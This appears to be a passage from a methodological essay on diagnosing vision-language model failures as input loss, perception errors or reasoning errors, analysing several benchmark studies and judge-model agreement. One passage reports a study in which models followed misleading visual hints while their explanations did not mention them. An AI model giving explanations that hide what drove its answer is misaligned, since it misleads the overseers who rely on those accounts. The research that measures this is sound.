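Sampling alone would be at fault for a score of 45%, though the score would look like a serious weakness in understanding people. The evaluator would need 120 frames to be sure of catching the glance once, and 240 to be sure of catching it twice, so that the eye movement might show.

Frame limits can also distort comparisons between models. For models that didn't take video files directly, Guo and colleagues sampled two frames per second, up to a limit of 500 frames for GPT-6 Astra and 60 for GLM-5.3-flash. For a clip of the median length, 76 seconds, GPT-6 Astra would receive 152 frames, almost certainly including one that shows a half-second glance. GLM-5.3-flash would have a 39% chance of receiving such a frame. Some of the difference between their video scores may therefore come from the frames they received.

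### More frames or the right frame

Raising the number of frames is an easy test for input loss. In *PerceptionComp* (2026), whose questions depend on several separate moments in a video, Qwen3-VL-8B improved from 27.0% with 16 frames to 34.8% with 64, and OpenAI's o3 improved from 34.0% with 16 frames to 43.54% with 50. Part of o3's gain may come from using different questions. The experiment supposedly used a fixed set of 500, but 43.54% of 500 isn't a whole number, and the figure exactly matches o3's score on the full set of 1,114.

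GPT-6 Astra's score on Humanity's Sixth Sense rose from 45.3% with at most 100 frames to 47.0% with 200 and 51.7% with 500. But at two frames per second, a clip shorter than 100 seconds never reaches 200 frames, so raising the limit from 200 to 500 changed nothing for more than half of the clips. The gain of 11 clips between those two limits must come from the longer clips or from chance. Claude Opus 5 scored slightly lower with 500 frames than with 100. Guo and colleagues conclude that a large general gain beyond about 100 frames is unlikely, and that their test can't detect a small one.

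Even a clear gain from more frames has two possible explanations. The extra frames may include a moment the model had not received, or they may give it more views of something it had received but misread. Both experiments compared smaller and larger numbers of evenly spaced frames, so neither can distinguish between these explanations.

To check whether the model missed a glance in a video because none of the 32 sampled frames showed it, the evaluator can replace the frame nearest to the glance with one that shows it. The number of frames stays the same, and nothing tells the model where to look. If this corrects the answer, the original failure was input loss. If the answer is still wrong, the evaluator sends the decisive frame alone. A correct answer then suggests that the model had overlooked the glance among the other frames, which is a perception error. This evidence is weaker because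 sending a single frame reveals that it matters.

A similar comparison can show whether resizing removed a detail the model needed. An evaluator can test the model with two crops of the woman's face, one enlarged from the frame the model received and the other taken from the original video. If the model answers correctly with the first crop, the frame contained the detail and the model missed it. If it answers correctly only with the second, resizing had destroyed the detail. To avoid giving away which face matters, the evaluator should send crops of every face in the frame.

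Downscaling can't explain why GPT-6 Astra's first answer left out the dropped handkerchief, because the film was only 320 by 240 pixels, too small for the test to shrink. The agent's threefold enlargement added no detail, but it probably gave the model more visual tokens for the same original pixels.

Changing the order of the frames tests whether the model uses the sequence of events. Guan and colleagues reversed short sequences so that their meaning changed, for example from a car parking to a car leaving, and GPT-4V couldn't tell the two versions apart. Reversing is more informative than shuffling when it changes the correct answer, because an unchanged answer is then wrong. If a model stays right after shuffling, the question may not depend on order. Any timestamps have to stay in their original places when the frames move, or the model could use them to restore the order.

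The table lists the main patterns an evaluator may find.

| Result | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| The model is right without the picture in repeated attempts | Counting a right answer as evidence of perception or reasoning | The model may still use the picture when it has it |
| It gives the same wrong answer with and without the picture | The claim that only an invented cue could explain the answer | A language prior or a missed cue |
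| Its answer follows the decisive edit but not a harmless one | An answer from language priors alone | A reasoning error, or a misreading of another cue |
| Its answer stays the same after the decisive edit, but it describes the new cue correctly | A missed edit | A reasoning error, or another cue that supports the old answer |
| A person can't answer from the frames the model received | Blaming the model's perception or reasoning for this failure | Input loss, perhaps with other errors behind it |
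| Swapping in the decisive frame corrects the answer | A general inability to read or interpret the cue | Input loss |
| An enlarged crop of the delivered frame corrects the answer | Input loss | A perception error, or a hint from the crop |
| Only a crop from the original video corrects the answer | A misreading of detail that the model had received | Input loss through reduced resolution |
| Reversing the frames should change the answer but doesn't | Correct use of the order of events | A language prior, or a failure to notice one of the events |

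## Comparing the model's own description with a verified one

If the model received the decisive frame and its answers depend on the picture, the evaluator can run a describe-then-answer test, in which the model first describes the picture or clip and then answers the question. A person or a judge model compares this description with a reference description, a human-checked account of what is visible that doesn't give away the answer. The evaluator then counts right and wrong answers separately for descriptions that passed this comparison and those that failed.

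For the clip of the woman with the heavy box, the reference might be "She lifts a box onto a shelf. Her eyes shut and her lips draw back for half a second. A man beside her extends his arm towards her shoulder." The words "pain" and "help" wouldn't appear in it. As with paired questions, a wrong answer suggests a reasoning error if the model's description matches the reference, and a perception error if it doesn't.

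With D for a correct description and A for a correct answer, the model's accuracy splits into two parts:

$$P(A) = P(D)\,P(A \mid D) + P(\text{not } D)\,P(A \mid \text{not } D)$$

This holds whether or not the description affected the answer, because every description either passes or fails. The difference between the two conditional accuracies is the propagation gap for whole descriptions instead of single cues, and hard pictures can inflate it in the same way.

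### Puzzles and their reference descriptions

Khezresmaeilzadeh, Zhong and Psounis (2026) ran this test on five models in *VRIQ*. Their benchmark has 1,391 puzzles like those in IQ tests, some with abstract shapes and some with natural images. The puzzles are very different from judgements about people, such as what someone in a picture felt, but they have definite answers.

The diagnostic set has 209 of these puzzles. In 98 of them the model has to find the missing cell of a grid, in 60 the next picture in a sequence, and in 51 the odd one out. In one grid puzzle, an arrow leads from an ice cube to a glass of water, and another leads from a chocolate bar to a question mark. The reference lists these pictures and the four options, but not what connects them.

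GPT-5.2 drafted the reference descriptions, with instructions to describe every panel and option without naming the rule or revealing the answer. A person then checked each draft against the picture and revised it if it broke any of these requirements. This works well for abstract shapes, where a text can give positions and counts without saying how they relate. It is harder for everyday objects. In the chocolate puzzle, one option reads "Melted chocolate in a bowl", which comes close to stating the rule.

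The diagnostic set also seems much easier than the full benchmark. GPT-4o solved 88% of its grid puzzles, compared with 30% of the abstract and 62% of the natural-image grid puzzles in the main test. The two tests used different prompts, and describing the picture first may have raised the score, but probably not by enough to explain the gap. The set also leaves out rotation and three-dimensional puzzles, where perception may well be hardest.

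### How far to trust the judge

The five models wrote a description, their reasoning and an answer, in that order, in one response. GPT-5.2 compared each description with the picture and the reference, then gave a short reason followed by a yes or no verdict. A description failed if it misidentified, invented or omitted something substantial, or got the arrangement of the panels wrong. Its instructions were to allow small omissions and to ignore whether the description was good enough to solve the puzzle. A description could therefore pass without the detail the answer depended on.

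People labelled all 1,045 descriptions by the same criterion and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 92.8% of them. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report a kappa, or agreement corrected for chance, of 0.86. (The published counts imply slightly less, about 0.84.)

That is high, but much of it comes from differences between the models. Most descriptions from LLaVA-1.6, the weakest model, failed and most of GPT-4o's passed, so a judge could do well just by telling good models from bad ones. For GPT-4o alone, the judge agreed with people 92.3% of the time. It also passed 92.3% of GPT-4o's descriptions. If people passed the same share, a judge that passed everything would have agreed with them just as often, and kappa for GPT-4o would be only about 0.46. The same calculation gives about 0.75 for Claude Opus 5 and 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

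As a check, Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same descriptions and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 97.4% of them. This agreement offers limited reassurance because the two models can share errors. GPT-5.2 disagreed with people on 75 descriptions but with Claude Opus 4.8 on only 27, so both models disagreed with people on at least 48.

Other work suggests that judge models can be both too lenient and too strict. In *Seeing Isn't Believing*, Khan, Suryanarayanan and colleagues (2026) planted errors in good answers about pictures and had four judge models score them against a reference answer. Depending on the judge, 15–22% of the faulty answers still got full marks. When the changes were harmless, such as a paraphrase, only 17–26% of the answers got full marks. A yes-or-no verdict that tolerates small omissions probably penalizes harmless differences less than a graded score does, but both kinds of mistake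 can still occur.

For this reason, an evaluator needs two numbers instead of one agreement rate. *Sensitivity* is the share of good descriptions that the judge passes, and *specificity* is the share of bad descriptions that it fails. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating both from examples that people have labelled, correcting the judge's results accordingly and giving a confidence interval. With *p* for the observed pass rate, *q₁* for sensitivity and *q₀* for specificity, the corrected pass rate is

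$$\theta = \frac{p + q_0 - 1}{q_1 + q_0 - 1}$$

Suppose a judge passes 95% of good descriptions and fails 85% of bad ones. If it passes 86% of a model's descriptions, the corrected rate is about 89%, so the overall result hardly changes. But nearly a third of the descriptions it failed would be good. Small groups of failures are the most vulnerable to a judge's mistakes, and a diagnosis depends on them. Human labels can also be wrong, and *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that their errors carry over into the estimates of the judge's accuracy.

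### Accuracy after a failed description

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues report how often each model answered correctly overall and how often it did so after a passing description. They don't tabulate accuracy after a failed description, but it follows from the identity:

$$P(A \mid \text{not } D) = \frac{P(A) - P(D)\,P(A \mid D)}{P(\text{not } D)}$$

For GPT-4o, the rounded percentages give (0.847 − 0.923 × 0.907) / 0.077, or about 0.13. The paper's counts for each type of puzzle allow an exact answer. GPT-4o got 177 puzzles right, 175 of them after a passing description, which leaves two right answers among the 16 puzzles where its description failed. The last column of the table shows the result of the same subtraction for every model.

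| Model | Right answers, of 209 | Descriptions passed, of 209 | Right after a passing description | Right after a failed description |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 56 | 25 | 13 of 25 (52%) | 56 − 13 = 43 of 184 (23%) |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 108 | 130 | 90 of 130 (69%) | 108 − 90 = 18 of 79 (23%) |
| GPT-4o | 177 | 193 | 175 of 193 (91%) | 177 − 175 = 2 of 16 (13%) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 190 | 179 | 163 of 179 (91%) | 190 − 163 = 27 of 30 (90%) |
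| GPT-5.6 Sol | 184 | 177 | 156 of 177 (88%) | 184 − 156 = 28 of 32 (88%) |

When the three older models failed to describe the picture correctly, their answers were about as good as guesses. LLaVA and Qwen were right 23% of the time in these cases, and guessing among four options would give 25%. GPT-4o got two out of 16 right, which is also compatible with guessing. LLaVA's description failed on 88% of the puzzles.

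Better perception would not necessarily solve the rest. Even among puzzles where the model's description passed, Qwen answered 40 of 130 incorrectly, and LLaVA 12 of 25. LLaVA's passing descriptions came mostly from odd-one-out puzzles, so its 52% accuracy on them is weak evidence of how well it would do on the others if it perceived them correctly.

The newer models were right almost exactly as often after a failed description as after a passing one. After a failed description, Claude Opus 5 was right 90% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 88%. The propagation gap is about one percentage point for each of them, compared with 78 for GPT-4o. The groups are small, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for accuracy after a failed description runs from about 4% to 36% for GPT-4o and from 74% to 97% for Opus 5. The pattern also appears in more than one type of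 puzzle. Opus 5 solved all 12 of the grid puzzles and 13 of the 15 sequence puzzles that it described badly.

GPT-4o also passed more often than either of the newer models, 92% of the time compared with 86% and 85%, although it solved fewer puzzles. It seems unlikely that GPT-4o had the best perception of the five, but an evaluator going by the descriptions alone would conclude that it did.

### Why a failed description may not matter

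A model may use a detail that it leaves out of its description. In *Beyond What They Say*, Rahimiakbar, Baghal Asl and colleagues (2026) took 50 scenes in which Qwen2.5-VL-7B had correctly named the colour of a shape, then added marks that pointed to a wrong option. The model chose that option in 44 scenes, and in 40 of them its explanation didn't mention the marks. In a separate test with both marks and a misleading text hint, a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, chose the suggested wrong answer on 19 of 22 questions without mentioning either.

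However, these models were explaining an answer, not listing everything in the picture. When Rahimiakbar and colleagues asked Qwen for its visual evidence and any hints it had noticed, the number of wrong answers that mentioned neither hint fell from six to zero out of 40. The VRIQ prompt requires the model to list all panels, entities and options, so omissions should be less common in its descriptions.

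In a more direct check, Yang, Chen and colleagues (*Perception or Reasoning?*, 2026) had four models describe pictures without knowing the question, then answer from their own descriptions alone. Averaged over 17 benchmarks, accuracy was only 0.1 to 3.4 points lower than with the picture. This suggests that descriptions usually keep most of the information a model uses to answer, although some of the accuracy may come from language priors. The four models included Gemma 3 27B and Llama 4 Scout, and none was as strong as Opus 5 or Sol.

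The same check would help explain the results for the newer models. If Opus 5 could solve the 27 puzzles from its own failed descriptions, the mistakes in them were harmless. If it couldn't, it must have used something in the picture that its descriptions omitted or got wrong.

The judge may also have been too strict. Human annotators disagreed with it about 13 of Opus 5's descriptions and 17 of Sol's. Even if all of these were good descriptions that the judge wrongly failed, and the models answered every one of those puzzles correctly, removing them would leave Opus 5 with 14 right answers out of 17 (82%) and Sol with 11 out of 15 (73%). Both would still be far above GPT-4o's 13%, so the judge's strictness can't be the whole explanation.

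However, the people applied the same criterion as the judge, and it may be too strict for this purpose. A puzzle can have a dozen panels and options. A description may fail because it calls a square a rectangle in one of the wrong options, even though the mistake has nothing to do with the answer. Kanade and Ganu's finding that 29% of Claude Sonnet 3.5's correct answers contained a perception error may have a similar explanation. An evaluator can check this by having people mark whether each mistake in a failed description involves a detail the answer depends on.

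The order in which the models work may be the most plausible explanation for the contrast with GPT-4o. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues list Opus 5 and Sol as thinking models, which can reason at length before they write their visible response. The prompt puts the description before the reasoning, but it controls only the visible text. A thinking model may have examined the picture and solved the puzzle before it starts the description. The description is then more like a summary, and a mistake in it can't affect reasoning that has already taken place. GPT-4o writes its description without this preliminary reasoning, so any mistake becomes part of the text from which it works out the answer.

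An evaluator can test this by turning thinking off, where the model allows it, or by asking for the description in a separate request that doesn't include the question. Neither change makes the description a complete record of what the model perceived. In the separate request, the model receives the picture again and can correct a detail it got wrong the first time.

All of this makes wrong answers from the strongest models harder to diagnose. Opus 5 gave 19 wrong answers, 16 of them after passing descriptions, and Sol gave 25, including 21 after passing descriptions. That is about 84% of each model's errors, but these are not necessarily reasoning errors. If a failed description doesn't mean that the model misread the puzzle, a passing one is weak evidence that it read everything correctly, especially when the judge allows small omissions. Some of the 16 and 21 cases probably are reasoning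 errors, and all of them are good candidates for closer inspection.

In the paper's first version, from February 2026, the team asked separate questions about details such as colour, number and position, and people sorted the failures on abstract puzzles. They attributed none of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's failures and under 4% of GPT-4o's to reasoning alone, and concluded that the bottleneck was almost entirely perceptual. In the October version, 40% of Qwen's wrong answers and 56% of GPT-4o's came after a description that a judge had passed. The puzzles were different, which may account for part of the change. But the method also matters, because a model that answers several detailed questions has more chances to fail at perception than one whose description is judged as a whole.

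### Adding the verified description

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues also gave the models the verified description along with the picture and the question, and told them that the description was reliable. This should help a model that had failed because it misread the picture.

Giving the models a reference description improved accuracy but did not eliminate errors. In several of the published examples, LLaVA first described the puzzle incorrectly and chose the wrong answer, then chose the right one when given the reference. In another, Qwen2.5-VL-7B identified everything in the picture correctly but applied the wrong rule, and it still answered incorrectly with the reference. This second failure is much better evidence of a reasoning error than a correct description alone, because the model had the correct details in words as well as in the picture.

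An improvement is harder to interpret. The reference description corrects misreadings, but it also divides the puzzle into panels and lists them in order, which may make the rule easier to find even for a model that had read the picture correctly.

### Giving a model image tools

Another way to improve perception is to let the model inspect the picture more closely. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3 with tools for cropping, enlarging and rotating images and for running code. The tools helped most on puzzles with difficult spatial relations. In the February version, o3 with tools solved 68% of the abstract rotation puzzles, while no other model solved more than 32%. The other models differed from o3 in both tools and reasoning ability, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gap was due to the tools. By October, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 85% of the abstract rotation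 puzzles without such tools.

The team published the tool calls for three puzzles. In the first, o3 had to continue a series of pictures of a turning compass. It cropped the pictures, rotated them by 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and picked the right option. The tools let it make a simple comparison instead of a difficult judgement about orientation.

In a puzzle about stacks of logs, o3 counted 1, 2, 2, 3 and 5 logs. It then treated the series as the Fibonacci sequence and looked for a stack of eight, even though that sequence starts 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, which contradicts its own counts. It also miscounted the logs in the answer options, where some were partly hidden, and gave the wrong answer.

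The third puzzle was a grid of black and white circles. Over nearly six minutes, o3 made 13 crops and ran a circle-detection program eight times, but it got several counts wrong. It also missed the rule, to remove any circle that was black in both of the first two columns. Correct counts alone might not have been enough to solve the puzzle, so this may be a mixed error of perception and reasoning. A right answer with tools may also come from the extra reasoning, as with the agents that Guo and colleagues tested.

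### Pictures about emotions and intentions

In *Visual Room 2.0*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a similar test to material that depends more on social inference. They collected 350 images with text from Reddit forums about happiness, sadness, humour and sarcasm. Each image came with three perception questions, including one that asked for a description of the scene, and three questions about its meaning, such as an emotion, an intention or a relationship.

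Li and colleagues then looked only at the images for which a model had answered all the perception questions correctly. Averaged over ten models, accuracy on the hardest questions about meaning was 60.8% for these images, compared with 61.2% for all the images. For GPT-5 it was 67.2%, compared with 67.8%. They conclude that understanding doesn't causally depend on perception.

Their comparison makes any effect look smaller than it is, because "all the images" includes those that the model perceived correctly. From the identity,

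$$P(A \mid D) - P(A) = P(\text{not } D)\,\big[P(A \mid D) - P(A \mid \text{not } D)\big]$$

If a model fails the perception questions for half the images, the published difference is half the real one. But the published difference is less than half a point, so the real one would still be less than one point, which is too small for this to explain the result.

A more likely reason is that the perception questions were often about details that don't help identify the emotion. The most common type was about attributes such as colour. A model can get the colour of a coat right and misread the wearer's expression, or the reverse. The accompanying text may also have revealed the emotion.

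The standard for descriptions was loose, too. Each description got two scores for similarity to the reference, one from a text-similarity program and one from Claude 4, and passed if their average was above 0.75. Two descriptions of the office clip that differ only in whether the woman winces or smiles would share nearly all their words, so the wrong one could easily pass. For questions about people, the judge should check separately each cue that the answer depends on.

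The order of the questions can also change the result. When Li and colleagues asked the perception questions first in the same conversation, most models did better on the questions about meaning, by as much as 15% on the hardest ones, but Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. A model may therefore make different mistakes in a describe-then-answer test than in normal use, so the evaluator should also run each question with the ordinary prompt and diagnose only the failures that occur with both prompts.

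## Replacing the model's perception and measuring the change

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues ran one version of a substitution test when they added a verified description to each puzzle. In a substitution test, the evaluator gives the model a better description of what is visible and measures how its answers change. The question, the answer options and the model that does the reasoning stay the same.

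In the clip of the woman with the heavy box, the model might first answer from its own description, which mentions a smile. It then answers the same question from a reference description, which mentions her shut eyes and drawn-back lips. If it answers that the man wants to help, the misread face probably caused the first mistake. If it instead answers that he is calming her anger, it has made a mixed error.

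The evaluator should compare the answers clip by clip, because average accuracy hides the clips where the new description made things worse. Suppose accuracy on 100 clips rises from 60% to 71%. The descriptions may have corrected 15 answers and spoiled four, or corrected 40 and spoiled 29. With *b* for corrected answers and *c* for spoiled ones, McNemar's test, a standard test for paired results, uses

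$$\frac{(b - c)^2}{b + c}$$

If the descriptions made no real difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. It is 6.4 in the first case and 1.8 in the second. Accuracy rises by 11 points in both, but only the first is good evidence that the descriptions helped.

### Two perceivers and two reasoners

A better reasoner might have helped as much as a better description. To find out, an evaluator needs to test all four combinations of a weak or strong model describing the clip and a weak or strong model answering from that description alone. Here are some invented results.

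| | Weak reasoner | Strong reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| Weak perceiver | 30% | 40% |
| Strong perceiver | 45% | 80% |

The better perceiver adds 15 points on its own and the better reasoner adds 10, but together they add 50. The other 25 points are the interaction. With the perceiver's strength as the first letter and the reasoner's as the second,

$$I = A_{SS} - A_{SW} - A_{WS} + A_{WW} = 80 - 45 - 40 + 30 = 25$$

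The share of the gain credited to perception therefore depends on the order of the upgrades. An evaluator would credit the perceiver with 15 points if they upgraded it first and 40 if they upgraded it last.

If no upgrade spoils a right answer, the interaction is the number of clips that need both upgrades minus the number that either upgrade alone can correct, all divided by the total number of clips. Clips that need both are mixed errors. Either upgrade alone can correct some clips because a strong reasoner sometimes makes up for a poor description, for example by guessing from the man's outstretched arm that the woman is hurt. An interaction of zero may mean there are no clips of either kind, or equal numbers of both.

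Yang and colleagues found that upgrading either a model's perception or its reasoning could correct many of the same errors. They gave their four models 200 questions from each of the 17 benchmarks. Two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, described each picture without being given the question, and the tested model used these descriptions to retry the questions it had failed. The stronger models then answered from the tested model's own descriptions. A correct answer counted as a success only if the stronger model could also answer correctly from the picture.

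Better descriptions corrected 43–48% of each model's failures, averaged over the benchmarks, and stronger reasoners corrected 33–43%. The published ratios imply that about 40% of the correctable failures could be corrected by either change, so we can't attribute those failures to perception or reasoning alone.

The balance also depended on the model, so we can't reliably tell from a benchmark's name whether perception or reasoning limits a particular model. On MME, a broad test of perception and simple reasoning, better descriptions corrected 55% of Qwen3-VL-2B's failures and stronger reasoners corrected 70%. For Gemma 3 27B, better descriptions corrected 79% and stronger reasoners 51%.

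On MathVista, a benchmark of mathematical questions about pictures, better descriptions helped all four models more than stronger reasoners did. Yang and colleagues take this to suggest that failures on a reasoning benchmark may not come mainly from poor reasoning. But for Qwen3-VL-4B, better descriptions corrected 15% of the failures, stronger reasoners corrected 6%, and about 82% remained wrong with either upgrade alone. Some of those probably needed both upgrades together, a case the published figures don't cover.

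These correction rates are probably too high, because each failed question got several new attempts and a success counted with either model's description, with or without the picture. A model that guessed independently among four options would be right at least once in four attempts 68% of the time. Real models don't guess independently, so the inflation should be smaller. An evaluator can measure it by giving the model the same number of new attempts with its own description.

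### Abstract puzzles, one picture at a time

In *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning*, Xinhe Wang (not the Wang of *Mementos*), Huang and colleagues (2025) applied the substitution test to puzzles that many researchers treat as tests of pure reasoning. They published the work in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology.

The experiments used three sets of puzzles in which the solver must work out a rule from a few examples. In Mini-ARC, the rule turns one small coloured grid into another. In Bongard-LOGO, one group of drawings shares a concept that another group lacks, and the solver decides where a new drawing belongs. In ACRE, six scenes show which objects make a board light up, and the solver predicts what other objects will do.

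The solver can find the rule only by comparing pictures, so a model that described them all together might include the rule in its description. Wang and colleagues therefore had the model describe each picture separately. If a shape turns from one picture to the next, the model can report where the shape is in each, but not that it has turned. The reasoning model then received all the descriptions along with the original pictures.

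In the first experiment, the same model wrote the descriptions and solved the puzzles.

| Puzzles | Model | Pictures only | Pictures and its own descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC | GPT-4o | 8.05% | 20.13% |
| Bongard-LOGO | GPT-4o | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| ACRE | LLaVA-1.5 | 22.0% | 34.5% |

In the second experiment, GPT-4o wrote the ACRE descriptions for LLaVA-1.5, and LLaVA-1.5's score rose to 82.5%. GPT-4o scored 93.0% from the pictures alone. The four ACRE scores, in order, are 22.0%, 34.5%, 82.5% and 93.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that perception explains most of the gap between the two models.

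The rise from 34.5% to 82.5% is the best evidence in the paper because LLaVA-1.5 had descriptions both times, and only the model that wrote them changed. But Wang and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o with LLaVA-1.5's descriptions, and GPT-4o's 93.0% comes from pictures without descriptions, so we can't calculate the interaction. An evaluator running the missing test would also have to remove the pictures, because otherwise GPT-4o could answer from them and avoid LLaVA-1.5's mistakes.

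Both models are old, so these results can't tell us what limits current models on such puzzles.

### Reasoning errors behind the misreadings

Wang and colleagues also read the models' written reasoning and labelled each failure by hand according to its earliest mistake. The table combines their labels for the example pictures and the test picture.

| Puzzles and input | Tasks | Failures | Perception errors | Reasoning errors |
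|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-ARC, pictures only | 50 | 44 | 39 | 5 |
| Mini-ARC, own descriptions added | 50 | 37 | 24 | 13 |
| Bongard-LOGO, pictures only | 100 | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| Bongard-LOGO, own descriptions added | 100 | 27 | 13 | 14 |
| ACRE, pictures only | 50 | 38 | 32 | 6 |
| ACRE, own descriptions added | 50 | 32 | 25 | 7 |
| ACRE, GPT-4o's descriptions added | 50 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

With pictures only, 103 of the 120 failures (86%) were perception errors, but the descriptions did not fix most of these failures. On Bongard-LOGO, the descriptions reduced perception errors by 19, but GPT-4o solved only 11 more puzzles. Reasoning errors rose by 8, mostly because mistakes in working out the rule rose from 5 to 12. On Mini-ARC, perception errors fell by 15, GPT-4o solved 7 more puzzles, and reasoning errors again rose by 8.

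So reasoning errors replaced about half of the misreadings that disappeared from these two sets. These cases were probably mixed errors that had been labelled as perception errors. A few may be new mistakes, because the extra text could make the rule slightly harder to find, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

On ACRE, by contrast, GPT-4o's descriptions removed all 25 remaining perception errors and added only two reasoning errors. The evidence that perception was the main obstacle is therefore much stronger for LLaVA-1.5 on ACRE than for GPT-4o on Mini-ARC, where GPT-4o still failed about 80% of the puzzles with descriptions. The error labels also depend on how people interpreted the models' explanations, and the paper doesn't report how often two labellers agreed.

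### What else a description changes

Wang and colleagues argue that any gain from a model's own descriptions can be "attributed solely to the mitigation of the perception bottleneck", because describing the pictures separately doesn't make the rule easier to find. We don't think this follows, because a description stage also adds computation, hints from the prompt's writers, and a text format that the model may handle better than pictures.

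The model writes a lot of extra text before it answers, and this alone might improve its reasoning. As a control, the evaluator can let it write the same amount about the pictures without asking for a description. Extra text doesn't always help, so the control has to use the same task and model.

The prompts also told the model to look for things people naturally notice, such as objects, colours and shapes. In these puzzles, choosing what to look at is part of the solution. A solver can treat a coloured grid as rows, single cells or larger shapes, and the rule may be obvious in only one of these views. To test whether the advice itself helps, the evaluator can add it to the pictures-only prompt. The evaluator can also use a neutral prompt for the descriptions, as Yang and colleagues did when they asked for every visible detail and told the model not to guess what the question might be.

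*VTPerception-R1* (2025) trains a model to describe only the evidence relevant to the question. This may well improve its answers, but deciding what is relevant already takes some reasoning, so a gain from such descriptions isn't evidence of better perception.

Finally, a language model may reason better about a list of positions than about a picture it has read perfectly. To test this, the evaluator can give the same information as a picture, for example by redrawing the puzzle with every object outlined and labelled. The evaluator can also have the model answer from its own description alone. When Yang and colleagues did this, average accuracy fell slightly. Turning pictures into text therefore doesn't usually produce gains of 11 to 13 points by itself, though puzzles made of many pictures may be an exception.

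These problems largely don't affect the rise from 34.5% to 82.5% on ACRE, because both scores come from runs with a description stage. GPT-4o's descriptions may still have been better organised as well as more accurate, or may have included some inferences. A person would have to check the descriptions for this.

Some researchers withhold the picture from the reasoner. *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?* (2026) gives a fixed text-only model the question and the tested model's description of the picture. A right answer must come from that description, a language prior or luck. The paper notes that some patterns, such as mazes, are hard to put into words, so a wrong answer may reflect the limits of text rather than a perception error.

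*Perception-Consistency Multimodal Large Language Models Reasoning via Caption-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025) tested one text-only reasoner on captions from Qwen2.5-VL models of four sizes. The reasoner scored above 75% with captions from the two largest. These results fill one column of the grid, but the larger models' captions may also contain more of the reasoning.

The cleanest design needs an exact text description of the image. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) counts a model's perception as correct only if it matches such a description, and grades its reasoning separately. No one can describe two people talking exactly, but a simulator can at least record everything its characters do.

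### The same scene as text and as video

Several theory-of-mind tests use simulated scenes for this reason. *MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu et al., 2024) has 600 two-option questions about 134 videos of a person looking for things in a house. Each question can come with the video, a text about the scene, or both. The paper tested GPT-4 on the text version and GPT-4V on the other two. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, and guessing would give 50%.

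| | Text | Video | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, all questions | 82.5 | 68.9 | 93.0 |
| GPT-4 or GPT-4V, all questions | 48.0 | 46.0 | 44.0 |
| People, false beliefs | 95.8 | 64.3 | 96.7 |
| GPT-4 or GPT-4V, false beliefs | 12.0 | 34.0 | 13.0 |

The overall scores suggest that the models were guessing, but on the questions about false beliefs, GPT-4 seems to have confused what is true with what a person believes. In these scenes, a person who wants a cupcake is about to open a cabinet that doesn't contain one, so the right answer is that the person thinks there is a cupcake inside. GPT-4 got only 12% of these questions right from the text, which lists what every cabinet contains.

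This is strong evidence of a reasoning error, because the model had the facts in words and still did much worse than chance. GPT-4V did less badly with only the video, perhaps because it couldn't tell what was in the cabinet. A better description of the scene can therefore lower a model's score when its reasoning is faulty.

The text and the video contain different information. The text lists the contents of closed cabinets, while the video can show a person walking past a wine glass without taking it. People scored about 14 points higher with the text than with the video, so a similar gain for a model wouldn't prove that it had misread the video.

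Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds*, note that the MMToM-QA videos can't always show whether the person noticed an object. They made simpler scenes on a grid, with a record of what each character can see. They told people who would see only the video beforehand that closed doors block a character's view. An evaluator who compares text with video should include rules like this in both versions.

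*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2024) came closer to a true substitution test for social judgements. It has 900 three-option questions about two people in a simulated home, for example whether one is helping or hindering the other. GPT-4o scored 50.6% in the ordinary test and 53.2% when the team gave it the true actions. Asking it to think step by step lowered its score to 45.2%.

Changing the method of reasoning helped these 2024 models much more than giving them the true actions, which added under three points. In the team's own system, LIMP, Gemini 1.5 Pro extracts the actions from the video, and GPT-4o then estimates how likely those actions would be if the person wanted to help, to hinder or neither. LIMP scored 76.6% with that last step and 55.3% without it, a difference of about 21 points.

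Correct actions might still matter more once the reasoning is better. Shi and colleagues don't report a score for LIMP with the true actions, but one of its failures suggests this is so. Sarah tells Michael to look for wine in the bathroom cabinet, although she knows there isn't any. Gemini incorrectly reported that he took wine from the cabinet. LIMP uses the reported actions to work out where the wine was, so it treated Sarah's directions as true and wrongly judged that she was helping him.

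### When the text leaves something out

Real footage has no simulator's record of what happened, so researchers use people's descriptions instead. *EgoToM* (Li, Veerabadran and colleagues, 2025) asked models about the goals, beliefs and next actions of people wearing head-mounted cameras. The models received either video frames or people's written narration of the same events. The GPT-4-Turbo figures in the table are approximate percentages because *Video-Only ToM* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) read them off the published charts.

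| What the model received | Goal: frames / text | Belief: frames / text | Next action: frames / text |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last action | 78 / 60 | 50 / 34 | 41 / 32 |
| The last 30 seconds | 87 / 82 | 53 / 48 | 44 / 45 |
| Everything up to the question | 83 / 85 | 45 / 47 | 42 / 44 |

When given only the last action, GPT-4-Turbo scored 18 points lower on goals with the narration than with the frames. In one clip, the narration omitted that the wearer was reaching for scissors. An evaluator who treated these narrations as perfect perception would wrongly conclude that the model had no perception errors to correct. With longer stretches of video, the model did about as well with the narration as with the frames, perhaps because it still received only 20 frames.

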